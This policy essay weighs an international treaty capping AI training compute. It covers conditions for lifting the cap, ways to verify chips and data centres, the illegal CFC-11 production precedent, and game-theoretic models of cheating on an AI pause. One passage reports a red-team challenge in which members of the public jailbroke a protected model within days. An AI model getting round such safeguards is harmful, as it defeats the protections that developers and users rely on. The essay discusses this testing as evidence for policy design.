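A fixed cap on computing power allows more capable AI as algorithms improve, so governments would need a way to lower it and, once AI was safe enough, to raise it. The eight treaty regimes in Finke's survey offer little guidance on lifting limits. They have rules for how a country can leave, and some have an expiry date, but none has a goal that would end the whole treaty once met.

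Finke judges possible conditions for raising a compute cap by four tests:

- Accuracy: does the condition show that the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to manipulate it?
- Sovereignty: can a country leave if its view of AI changes?
- Verifiability: can everyone agree that the condition has been met?
- Precedent: has something similar worked in an earlier treaty?

He would give accuracy the most weight and precedent the least. Sovereignty comes second because a country that cannot leave legally may cheat instead.

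One of Finke's examples shows how hard it would be to write an accurate condition for raising the limit. Developers invited people to try to get a protected model to give harmful answers. In about 3,000 hours, nobody succeeded on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised the limit too early.

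Finke recommends a fixed period of five years for a new organisation to work out the conditions for resuming development. These would have to cover AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Unlike the ozone negotiators, he would impose limits from the start, because AI is advancing so fast.

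Members could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that suddenly obtains enough chips to train at the limit and starts to build a data centre. Members would need to leave in time to stay ahead of it, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. The notice period would be shorter than roughly 70 per cent of those in a study of 86 international agreements.

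Finke's reasoning assumes a cap high enough that an outsider would need a frontier data centre to reach it. Under MIRI's cap, 1,000 chips would be enough, and an outsider could probably install those much sooner. The same logic would call for even shorter notice of withdrawal, but MIRI demands a year. The two plans differ because Finke assumes that members cannot stop an outsider from building, while MIRI expects them to use force if necessary. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up.

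### Evidence that would settle it

Compute will remain a useful measure if efficiency rises slowly enough for governments to keep lowering the cap. AI companies already have much of the evidence on this. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between people, data and compute, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. Independent researchers could also repeat Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with much larger models, and test how quickly a team improves its methods with a fixed amount of compute.

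Researchers could narrow the range quickly with a smaller experiment. They could train a new model with 10²² FLOP, which takes about a week on sixteen H100s, and compare it with GPT-4, which came out in March 2023 and used about 2,100 times as much. If the new model matched GPT-4 at the end of 2026, efficiency would have risen at least seven- or eightfold a year. Researchers should train one version with help from larger models and one without, because a cap would affect the two differently. If the version without help came close to GPT-4, a compute cap would probably need strict limits on research from the start. If even the version with help fell far short, lowering the cap each year might be enough.

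## Whether cheating would be detected

Counting computing power is of little use if a country can exceed its limit unnoticed. The parties to the Montreal Protocol faced this problem in the 2010s, when someone produced large amounts of CFC-11 for years after every country had agreed to stop.

### How scientists found the illegal CFC-11

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 mainly to blow the bubbles in insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, so its concentration in the air should have kept falling at a predictable rate. Sunlight destroys about a fiftieth of the gas each year, while old foam and refrigerators leak more into the air. If the concentration falls more slowly than predicted, there is probably a new source.

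In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. A simple calculation put the rise in emissions at about 13,000 tonnes a year, or a quarter, though more detailed simulations suggested that changes in the atmosphere might account for up to half of the apparent rise. The difference in CFC-11 concentration between the Northern and Southern Hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north. Air that reached Hawaii with extra CFC-11 also carried other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

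A year later Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced part of the rise to eastern China. They used readings from the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan, and weather models to work out where the air behind each spike had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained roughly half of the global rise. The researchers could not say where the rest came from, because much of the world is out of range of any monitoring station.

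People can identify individual factories that instruments on distant islands cannot. In 2018 the Environmental Investigation Agency contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 companies in ten provinces told its investigators that they used CFC-11. The Chinese authorities inspected the industry and closed illegal plants. Between 2018 and 2019 global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes a year, returning to their 2008–2012 average.

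The cheating lasted about five years before anyone reported it, even though the evidence could be measured in the air. A training run leaves no such evidence for scientists in other countries to collect. It uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does a data centre that answers customers' questions.

### What could take the place of the air samples

The best substitute is the chips, since frontier training needs so many of them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) reports that the compute used in frontier training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Inspectors could track chips much as they track nuclear material. States declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors check these declarations through visits, measurements and surveillance of facilities, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023).

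A country could cheat by misusing the chips it had declared or by hiding others. No single method would catch both.

| Method | What it can show | Is it ready? | What it costs in secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip declarations and counts | How many AI chips a country has, and where | Yes, though smuggling leaves gaps | The size and location of its AI industry, perhaps including military sites |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether the declared chips are still there | Yes | The layout and equipment of the building |
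| Satellite images and power data | Large undeclared buildings | Yes, but small sites are easy to miss | Little, apart from electricity records |
| Monitoring built into hardware | Where chips are, or what they are doing | Mostly not; estimates run from one to four years | Little if it works, a lot if someone can use it to spy |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and false records | Yes | Anything the staff know |
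| Intelligence services | Things hidden from inspectors | Yes, but coverage is uncertain | The accuser may have to reveal its sources |

The verification methods that are ready to use mostly depend on people physically entering buildings. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* concludes that such access can often make up for missing technology, but that the vast majority of the approaches it reviews need years of research before they can be used.

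### Finding the chips

*Mechanisms to Verify* recommends tracking the chips instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and developers may learn to link many small sites together. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left the building.

Later, chips could report their own location by replying to signals from several servers at known positions. Since no signal travels faster than light, a chip whose reply takes 10 milliseconds for the round trip must be within 1,500 kilometres of that server. The chip would sign its reply with a secret key, so the method would fail if someone could extract the key.

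Plan A aims to locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Astral Codex Ten explains that most of them are in data centres too big to hide, and that officials could trace the others through the records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. But sales records identify only the first buyer. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about a third of China's total computing power.

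Under a treaty China would have agreed to declare these chips, so officials should find far more of them than American officials can now. But even a small remainder matters. If 660,000 chips are a third of China's total, the total is about 2 million, and 1.5 per cent of that is 30,000. At the speed assumed for H100s earlier, 30,000 well-connected chips could perform:

- 10²⁴ FLOP, where MIRI's ban begins, in about nine hours
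- 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the estimate for GPT-4, in about eight days
- 10²⁷ FLOP, the highest of the proposed bans, in just over a year

Tracking 98.5 per cent of chips therefore cannot enforce a ban as strict as MIRI's. Plan A doesn't require such strict enforcement, because it claims only that a hidden project would take more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. That claim is less certain than the 98.5 per cent figure suggests. In *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the project write that many of them had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain substantially uncertain.

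### Checking what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they need to know what the owner does with them. The owner could keep a register of every job, and inspectors could check whether enough unexplained chip time was left for an illegal training run. This is harder when the cap on training compute is lower. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could reach MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours, or 0.3 per cent of a year, so inspectors would have to account for the other 99.7 per cent to be sure that nobody had broken the limit. A cap of 10²⁷ FLOP would be much easier to check, because the same data centre would need more than three years to reach it.

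Inspectors also need a way to check that the register is accurate. Article VII of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* would let them measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun declared jobs at their own site to see whether the results match. Power readings alone are weak evidence when a government wants to mislead inspectors. Reruns are stronger evidence, but only if both countries trust the computers used for them.

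A simpler idea in *Mechanisms to Verify* is to restrict the cables between chips. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to the outside. The slow connections could carry the text of a chatbot's answers but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange during training. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing any code, and the scheme would need only small changes to existing equipment.

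Another approach adds a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor would take snapshots of the chip's memory, or control which other chips the chip could communicate with. Its casing would destroy the processor if anyone tried to tamper with it. *Mechanisms to Verify* estimates that one version would take less than two years to design and test, and that technicians could then fit it to existing chips.

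Secure hardware could help a conditional treaty, under which governments rely on one another's tests of AI models. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program in a protected area, so both sides can agree on the test without seeing each other's secrets. It is doubtful that this protection would keep out a foreign intelligence service, and secure hardware can't improve a bad test.

Estimates of when all this could be ready are fairly similar. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) finds that, even under pessimistic assumptions, countries could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V* cites an estimate of perhaps four years for one kind of chip security, but its drafters hope to fit devices to existing chips in one or two years if governments are already tracking the chips. Astral Codex Ten also gives one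 to two years for Plan A. Its author, Scott Alexander, has recommended grants to organisations working on the technology.

These estimates count from the start of a serious effort, which has hardly begun. Friedman reports in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, according to Plan A's own assessment, core work on inspections, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track.

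### People who know

A large secret project needs staff, any of whom might disclose it. *Mechanisms to Verify* expects interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking compliance with a wide range of rules, from those on how a company trains its models to those on how many chips a factory makes. These methods need no new technology, and they could reveal a false register that had passed every technical check.

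But informants can take a long time to appear. The Soviet Union signed the ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then ran a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments began to understand its scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Interviews could also expose cheating more easily in the United States than in China, because an engineer in California who reports a secret training run may lose a job, while one in a Chinese military laboratory risks much harsher punishment.

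Intelligence services have a mixed record too. In 2009 the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a uranium enrichment plant inside a mountain, before the plant began operating. Six years earlier, American and British intelligence had wrongly concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons.

### When proof of compliance gives away secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in "Why Arms Control Is So Rare" (2020) that verification often fails because inspecting a country's weapons closely enough to rule out cheating may also show an enemy where to attack or how weak the country is. In their view, better instruments alone don't fix this. If no level of access is both revealing enough for one side and safe enough for the other, the two sides won't reach an agreement, even when both would prefer one. Coe and Vaynman found this problem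 in the rivalry of the great powers between the world wars, in the Cold War and in Iraq after 1991.

Iraq had some reason for its suspicion. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections there to eavesdrop on the Iraqi government.

The risk that inspections will expose secrets is worse for AI because the same chips can do both civilian and military work. Inspectors who check for forbidden training might learn about military software or copy a company's best methods. A list of data centres would also show a rival which sites to bomb, which matters more under MIRI's draft agreement because it allows parties to bomb data centres.

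Engineers answer that inspectors don't need to see the secrets. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes how this could work:

1. Sensors on the data centre's network cables record the work that the chips do.
2. The inspecting country receives only a hash of each record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record but doesn't reveal what is in it. The owner keeps the records.
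3. Later, the inspecting country picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner must put the matching records into sealed computers that have no connection to the outside.
4. Those computers check the records, partly by running the work again, and report only an agreed answer, such as whether a job was training.

A small random sample can be enough to detect cheating. If one job in every thousand is illegal and the inspectors pick 3,000 jobs at random, the chance that they miss all the illegal ones is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. This assumes that the sensors recorded every job and that the sealed computers can identify an illegal one.

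Cankaya, who works at MIRI, thinks engineers could in principle build the system from parts already on sale, and that it should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the equipment it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. The paper is a working draft that invites readers to find mistakes. Cameras or guards would still have to watch the equipment all the time, because nobody knows how to make hardware that a determined government can't tamper with.

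False alarms would be another difficulty. A record might fail to match its hash because someone cheated or because a cosmic ray changed one digit in a chip's memory. The system might screen millions of jobs a day, so even one false alarm per million would produce several suspicious results daily. The agreement would soon collapse if the parties treated each one as a violation, but dismissing them all as faults would give a cheat a ready excuse. Cankaya wants the parties to measure how often the system goes wrong before they rely on it, and to agree in advance how to investigate suspicious results.

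Others would accept the loss of secrecy. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading AI companies. They could read messages, code and records of experiments, question employees and use AI to search for violations. Many companies already record much of this for their own purposes, so the inspections could start without new technology. Inspectors could also enforce rules that can't be enforced by counting chips, such as a ban on letting AI systems design their successors.

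Inspectors would learn more than foreign spies do. A spy gets some documents, often late, and may be caught, whereas these inspectors would see everything as it happened. The article therefore understates the harm when it argues that spies can steal most of these secrets anyway. If one country later left the agreement, it would take its rival's best methods with it. The proposal covers AI companies, but inspectors would also have to enter military laboratories, where the secrets that Coe and Vaynman had in mind are mostly kept. Still, a government that thought uncontrolled AI might kill everyone could decide to accept the loss of its trade secrets.

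### Failures that a government doesn't know about

In most proposals, each government would supervise its own companies, but a regulator can fail without its own government noticing, let alone a foreign one. This seems to have happened with CFC-11, when China reported almost no production because its officials didn't know about the illegal plants, or at least didn't tell Beijing.

In the same years, local officials in Shandong and Hebei, where Rigby and his colleagues traced most of the gas, under-reported ordinary air pollution and disabled monitors to protect their factories, because their careers depended on economic growth. Enforcement improved after the central government sent inspectors who didn't answer to the provinces. Officials in a city proud of its AI company might shield it in a similar way.

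The United States also has trouble detecting violations. American officials were supposed to keep advanced chips out of China, but hundreds of thousands got through. The White House accord lets companies hire their own auditors, who may not report problems for fear of losing a client.

A hidden training run produces an equally capable model whether it is government policy or a regulator's mistake, so the distinction hardly matters to a rival at first. But a government deceived by one of its companies has good reason to shut the project down, as China did with the foam makers, while a government that ordered the project will try to hide it better. Foreign inspectors who visit companies directly would reduce the dependence on national regulators. China already lets international inspectors work alongside its own authorities at some civilian nuclear plants.

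### "We can't verify"

David Sacks, a leading adviser to President Trump on AI, argues that none of this would work with China. In September 2026 he told Fox News that "we don't have trust and we can't verify", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). He contrasted this with the Cold War, when, in his view, the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

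Sacks is right in one respect, because nobody currently has a tested system that could prove what happens inside a Chinese data centre without exposing its secrets. If the two presidents signed a cap tomorrow, they would have to rely on inspectors, satellites and spies, which probably could not verify a strict cap.

But Sacks presents this as impossible, and he offered no technical argument in the remarks that the Associated Press reported. The technical literature contradicts him. Its estimates of a few years may be too hopeful, since many of them come from people who want an agreement, and no hostile government has yet tried to defeat the equipment, but they are still better supported than his claim that verification can't be done.

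The Cold War comparison also weakens his argument. In 1972 the United States accepted limits on missiles that it could check only from a distance, mainly by satellite. American inspectors didn't begin visiting Soviet missile sites until 1988. Verification became possible because the two governments worked on it for years, despite distrusting each other throughout.

The distrust is mutual. A social media account linked to Chinese state media, quoted by the Associated Press, said that serious talks could begin only after the United States had shown that its safety rules worked on its own companies. Friedman points out that even a "trustless" system requires each side to trust the first declarations, the monitoring equipment and the people who settle disputes, and to trust that the other side isn't using inspections to spy.

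### Trying it before signing

The United States and the Soviet Union once settled a similar argument by experiment. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US Senate didn't approve the treaty for sixteen years, largely because of doubts about measuring Soviet explosions. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure a blast at its test site with their own instruments. By 1990 the governments had agreed on verification rules, and the treaty entered into force that year.

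The US government could start by testing detection at home, hiding a few thousand AI chips in ordinary buildings and having a separate team look for them with sales records, satellite images and electricity data. If the team found nearly all of them, Plan A's target would look realistic. If it missed a tenth, the treaty's designers would have to assume a much larger hidden project.

A second experiment would need a working data centre fitted with monitoring equipment. One team would mix forbidden training runs with normal work, another would try to detect those runs, and a third would try to steal the data centre's secrets through the equipment. Running this for several months would show how many violations the system missed, how many false alarms it raised and whether any secrets leaked.

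The United States and China could then repeat the experiment together, each testing equipment the other had made. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the US government use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that cooperation between rivals carries risks. A joint test could teach each side how to defeat the equipment, for example, so it would be wise to begin with old chips in a data centre that does no secret work.

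Sacks would have a much stronger case if cheaters could still evade the verification system after several rounds of improvement, or if the system worked only when inspectors could see secret information. If it caught nearly every violation and leaked nothing, the main obstacle would be persuading the US and China to install it.

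## Whether a member would gain by cheating

No court or police force can make a government keep a treaty, so the economist Scott Barrett argues in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty can last only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that its terms make joining and complying each country's best choice. Catching a country that cheats therefore helps only if the other members can respond in a way that leaves it worse off than if it had complied.

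### Why cutting CFCs paid and cutting carbon often doesn't

Suppose two countries, A and B, are each deciding whether to cut emissions of a harmful gas. The gas spreads around the world, so a cut by either country brings each of them $2 billion in benefits. But the country that makes the cut pays the whole cost.

If a cut costs $1 billion, the gains in billions of dollars are as follows, with A's first:

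| Cheap cuts, as with ozone | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| A cuts | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| A does not cut | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

A does better by cutting, whatever B does, because it gets 3 instead of 2 or 1 instead of 0. The same is true for B, so neither has any reason to cheat.

If a cut costs $3 billion, the table changes:

| Expensive cuts, as with climate | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
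| A cuts | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| A does not cut | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Now A and B each do better by not cutting, whatever the other does. Both therefore gain nothing, although each would have gained $1 billion if both had cut. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Together, the two countries gain from a $3 billion cut that brings $4 billion in benefits, but the one that pays for it gets only half the benefit. In a world of nearly 200 countries, most would get far less than half.

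Barrett (2008) reports in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* that after a conference in Toronto in 1988, Austria, Denmark, Italy and Luxembourg each promised to cut their emissions by 20 per cent by 2005, and none of them did.

The law professor Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compares estimates of how the two treaties would have affected the United States. The ozone estimates come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in the late 1980s, and the climate estimates from Nordhaus and another economist, Joseph Boyer.

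| Effect on the United States | Montreal Protocol, in 1985 dollars | Kyoto Protocol, in 1990 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $21 billion | $325 billion |
| Benefit if the other parties also complied | $3,575 billion | $12 billion |
| Benefit if the United States acted alone | $1,373 billion | about zero |
| Net result with the other parties | gain of $3,554 billion | loss of $313 billion |
| Net result alone | gain of $1,352 billion | loss of $325 billion |

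The ozone benefits are so large because the EPA counted skin cancers and cataracts as far ahead as 2165. It expected more than five million American deaths from skin cancer without controls, and about 200,000 if CFC use fell by half. Sunstein's rough estimate of the benefits for the whole world, which stops at 2060, is about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of the EPA's figure for the United States alone. But the benefits of acting alone would still have covered the cost if they had been 65 times smaller.

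The United States banned CFCs in most aerosol sprays on its own in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol. By then, American consumers had already cut their demand for the sprays by more than half.

The treaty was still worth having, because American cuts alone would only have delayed the damage. The EPA expected the world to lose 50 per cent of its ozone by 2100 without controls, 49 per cent if only the United States cut CFCs, and 1.2 per cent under the Protocol. Legal Planet's *Climate change ozone depletion and the New York Times* (2019) adds that the treaty kept countries nearer the equator from starting to make the chemicals. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the CFC emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the Montreal Protocol did make a difference, whereas some economists have argued that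 self-enforcing treaties only formalise what governments would have done anyway.

Kyoto looked worse to American officials than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country is better off if everyone complies than if no one does, but on these figures the United States would lose $313 billion even if everyone complied. Developing countries had no targets, so Nordhaus and Boyer expected the treaty to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. They also expected the worst damage from warming to fall on other countries.

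Magraw (2008) objects that cost-benefit analysis cannot meaningfully be applied to climate change. Sunstein doesn't vouch for the figures, and notes that other economists estimate much greater damage from warming. He claims only that American politicians of both parties believed something like these figures, which is enough to explain why no senator supported the treaty.

### How a treaty can punish cheats

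The simplest punishment is for the other members to stop complying too. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that members of an environmental treaty do more when a country joins and less when one leaves, which rewards joining and punishes leaving.

This can hold a small group together but not a large one. Suppose there are ten countries and, as in the climate example, each cut costs the country making it $3 billion and brings every country $2 billion. If two countries cut, each gains $1 billion. If one of them stops, the other would lose money by carrying on alone, so it stops too. The country that cheated then loses its $1 billion gain, so neither wants to leave. But a third country already gets $4 billion from the first two without paying anything, and would get only $3 billion if it joined, so it stays out, as do the other seven. If all ten had cut, each would have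 gained $17 billion. In Barrett's 1994 models, self-enforcing treaties also achieve little when many countries share the resource.

An AI agreement could begin with only two countries, the United States and China, which makes this kind of punishment more promising. But the punishment works only if the other country can respond before the cheating country has won.

Members can also penalise a cheat in other ways, but Barrett thinks the penalty must be one they would want to carry out. In 2002, for example, the United States broke world trade rules by putting tariffs on imported steel. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, such as citrus fruit from Florida, and President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the EU had imposed any. Barrett thinks the EU's threat was believable because its tariffs would have hurt only the United States.

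Kyoto's penalties did not stop a member from gaining by cheating, because a country that missed its target had to impose the extra cuts on itself. The other members could also stop it from trading emission permits, but if it was a large seller, this would raise the price for everyone who needed to buy them.

The Montreal Protocol's threat to restrict trade with non-parties was more believable because the restrictions also kept production from moving to those countries. Barrett says the parties never had to carry out the threat.

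A trade penalty can make complying the better choice for a country that expects others to comply. Suppose that in the climate example, a country that cuts refuses to trade with one that doesn't, and this costs the cheat $2 billion. Cheating while the other country cuts now brings nothing, whereas complying brings $1 billion. But if A expects B not to cut, A still does better by not cutting. *Earth stewardship* calls this a coordination problem, in which countries may settle on a good outcome or a bad one depending on what they expect of one another. Barrett says in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that the Paris Agreement doesn't give countries the assurance they need to expect the good outcome.

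Harsher penalties aren't always better. Barrett points out that more severe threats are usually less believable, and that countries facing heavy penalties may insist on weaker limits. This is a problem for the MIRI draft, which relies on the threat to bomb a cheat's data centres. China might doubt that the United States would risk a nuclear war to stop a training run, and the United States might doubt the same of China. A government would find it much easier to respond to cheating by restarting its own AI development.

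### What cheating on an AI pause would be worth

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines whether the threat to restart would be enough. Gan imagines a pause between two countries, one of which is six months ahead. Both stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research. Either could break out by secretly resuming development in the hope of gaining a decisive lead.

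Gan gives a country 1 point for surviving and 4 more for full control over the future, or 2 if the countries share control equally. He multiplies the points by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe and subtracts the cost of development or delay:

| Outcome for one country | Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Points if it survives | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It breaks out and the rival does not respond | 80% | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
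| Both hold back | 90% | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 60% | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 80% | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The choice between advancing and holding back is a prisoner's dilemma. A country gets more by advancing, whether its rival holds back (3.2 instead of 2.5) or advances (1.0 instead of 0.6). Without monitoring, both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although each would get 2.5 if both held back.

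Monitoring changes this by giving the rival a chance to respond. If the rival discovers the breakout in time, it can restart its own programme, which turns the breakout into an ordinary race. Its threat to restart is believable because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. The cheating member also gets 1.0, less than the 2.5 it would have had by keeping the agreement.

The amount of monitoring needed follows in four steps:

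1. Let *q* be the chance that the rival discovers a breakout in time. On average, the cheat gets *q* × 1.0 + (1 − *q*) × 3.2.
2. Keeping the agreement gives 2.5. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if *q* is at least (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.
3. Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a breakout in progress. The chance of finding nothing in *w* months is e^(−*mw*). To keep this at or below 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 68 per cent, *mw* must be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.383.
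4. The response window, the time a country has to find a breakout and answer it, is 12 months at the start of the pause. So *m* must be at least 0.383 ÷ 12 = 0.032 findings a month, or about one every 31 months.

A 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter a member from cheating, because it would gain 0.7 if it went undetected and lose 1.5 if it were caught.

The monitoring must also be worth its cost, which Gan assumes is 27 × *m* for each country. An agreement is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country would pay for more than 1.5 ÷ 27 = 0.056 findings a month. The required 0.032 costs about 0.86, which leaves each country with 1.64, still better than the 1.0 from racing. McEvoy and a co-author had already found that costly enforcement similarly reduces the number of situations in which cooperation on environmental treaties is worthwhile.

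### Why the response window shrinks

In Gan's example, the country six months behind would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. It gets about 81 per cent of its initial progress by learning from the leader, and it has less left to learn as the gap closes.

A pause on AI development doesn't stop anyone from installing more chips. Gan assumes that each country's computing power doubles every six months. A country that waits a year before cheating has four times as much, so it can make the same progress faster. The visible gap between the two countries' models hasn't changed, but the leader has less time to respond.

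| Months into the pause | Response window | Findings a month needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

The countries will pay for enough monitoring only while the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months. The window shrinks to that length in month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but it would cost more than the agreement was worth. Plan A's pause would last about five years, more than three times as long as those 18.9 months.

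The last month in which the agreement holds depends heavily on Gan's assumptions:

| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, and inspectors check it | 25.5 |
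| The leader would get 60 per cent of the control after a race | 2.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and learns nothing from it | It never holds |

Matching safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. The agreement is less stable when the leader expects to win most of the control after a race, because the follower then gains less from holding back and has more reason to cheat.

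When the countries have equal computing power, the follower could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement would be possible only if monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, a window of about 3.4 months would be enough at the start.

In the model, the window shrinks only because computing power keeps growing, so a pause that also froze the number of chips would keep the window open. The council in the MIRI draft could do this with its power to cap chip output. Plan A, which lets computing power grow, would need to restrict that growth during the pause to avoid the problem Gan describes.

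### How far to trust the model

Nobody has measured the payoffs. Gan says that no evidence guides the values he gives to survival and control, and the price of monitoring is also an assumption. Month 18.9 therefore illustrates how an agreement could run out of time, but is weak evidence of how long a real one would last.

Monitoring also doesn't rule out a race. A country that expects its rival to cheat still does better by cheating too, just as a country in the trade example does better by not cutting if it expects the other not to cut. The agreement would hold only if each government expected the other to comply.

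A country that tried a breakout anyway would also succeed 68 per cent of the time. Gan's threshold makes cheating unattractive only to a government that weighs average outcomes as he does, so a more reckless one might take the risk. To reduce the chance of success to 5 per cent, the countries would need about 0.25 findings a month, four and a half times as many as they would pay for.

Gan also assumes that being overtaken, even temporarily, is itself a disaster. In his example, a follower that broke out at the start of a three-year pause would pass the paused leader. But the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The breakout would be worth attempting only if the follower could use its temporary lead, for instance to attack the leader's computer systems.

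The model leaves out false alarms and the secrets inspectors might learn, both of which would make an agreement harder. It also fixes the leader's response window at 12 months. If that window shrank too, the agreement might last only until month 12.4.

Gan checks whether the agreement would hold at each date separately, and doesn't work out how governments would behave if they foresaw its collapse. If both expected it to collapse in month 19, each might prefer to cheat in month 17, before its rival did. But governments that expected to renew the agreement many times would have more to lose by breaking it.

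### What if a government sees the danger differently?

The payoffs depend on how likely a government thinks a catastrophe is. Gan's formulas give quite different results when only the risks change:

| What the government believes | Unanswered breakout | Both hold back | Both race | Waiting while the rival advances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| There is no risk of catastrophe | 4.2 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
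| Gan's example | 3.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| A race has an 80 per cent risk instead of 40 | 3.2 | 2.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| A breakout by one country has a 40 per cent risk instead of 20 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.4 |

A government that sees no risk gains little from a pause except the money it saves on development. Monitoring would need a 70 per cent chance of catching a breakout, or 0.10 findings a month, to deter this government, but it would pay for only 0.022 findings a month. Both countries have to find the agreement worthwhile, so whether it is possible depends on the less worried one.

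Strong fear of a race can also undermine the agreement. If a race has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, a country that catches its rival cheating does better to wait (a payoff of 0.6) than to restart (−0.2). The rival knows this, so it can cheat without fear of a response, however good the monitoring is. This is the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses.

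The last row describes a government that thinks a breakout is about as dangerous as a race, and so would rather hold back than cheat, even if nobody would ever find out. With the other numbers unchanged, this happens once the risk from a breakout passes 34 per cent. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them leaves to chase a hare. Each country would still race if it expected the other to, so monitoring would serve mainly to reassure each that the other was holding back. *Why AGI is not like climate change* expresses the hope that evidence of uncontrollable models would bring about this shift.

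Gan also tries the risks that his model of AI development produces, instead of the ones he chose for the example. A race has an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe, and a three-year pause only 2.3 per cent. At first the leader would not dare to restart the race, so the threat to do so isn't believable and the agreement can't hold. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat believable, and the agreement holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race has a 28 per cent risk, the agreement collapses almost immediately because the pause is worth too little.

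### Finding out which game it is

Some of these assumptions can be tested. Gan infers that 81 per cent of progress comes from learning from the leader, but nobody has measured this directly. If the true figure were 41 per cent, the agreement would hold only until month 2.5. American companies have kept some of their strongest models from the public, so researchers could check whether Chinese developers slowed down when they had less to learn from.

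Governments could also study how much a temporary lead is worth. If a rival could steal the winning model, or if similar models soon became free to download, a breakout would be worth much less than 3.2. Military exercises could test what a country could do with AI six months ahead of its opponent's, especially in cyberattacks.

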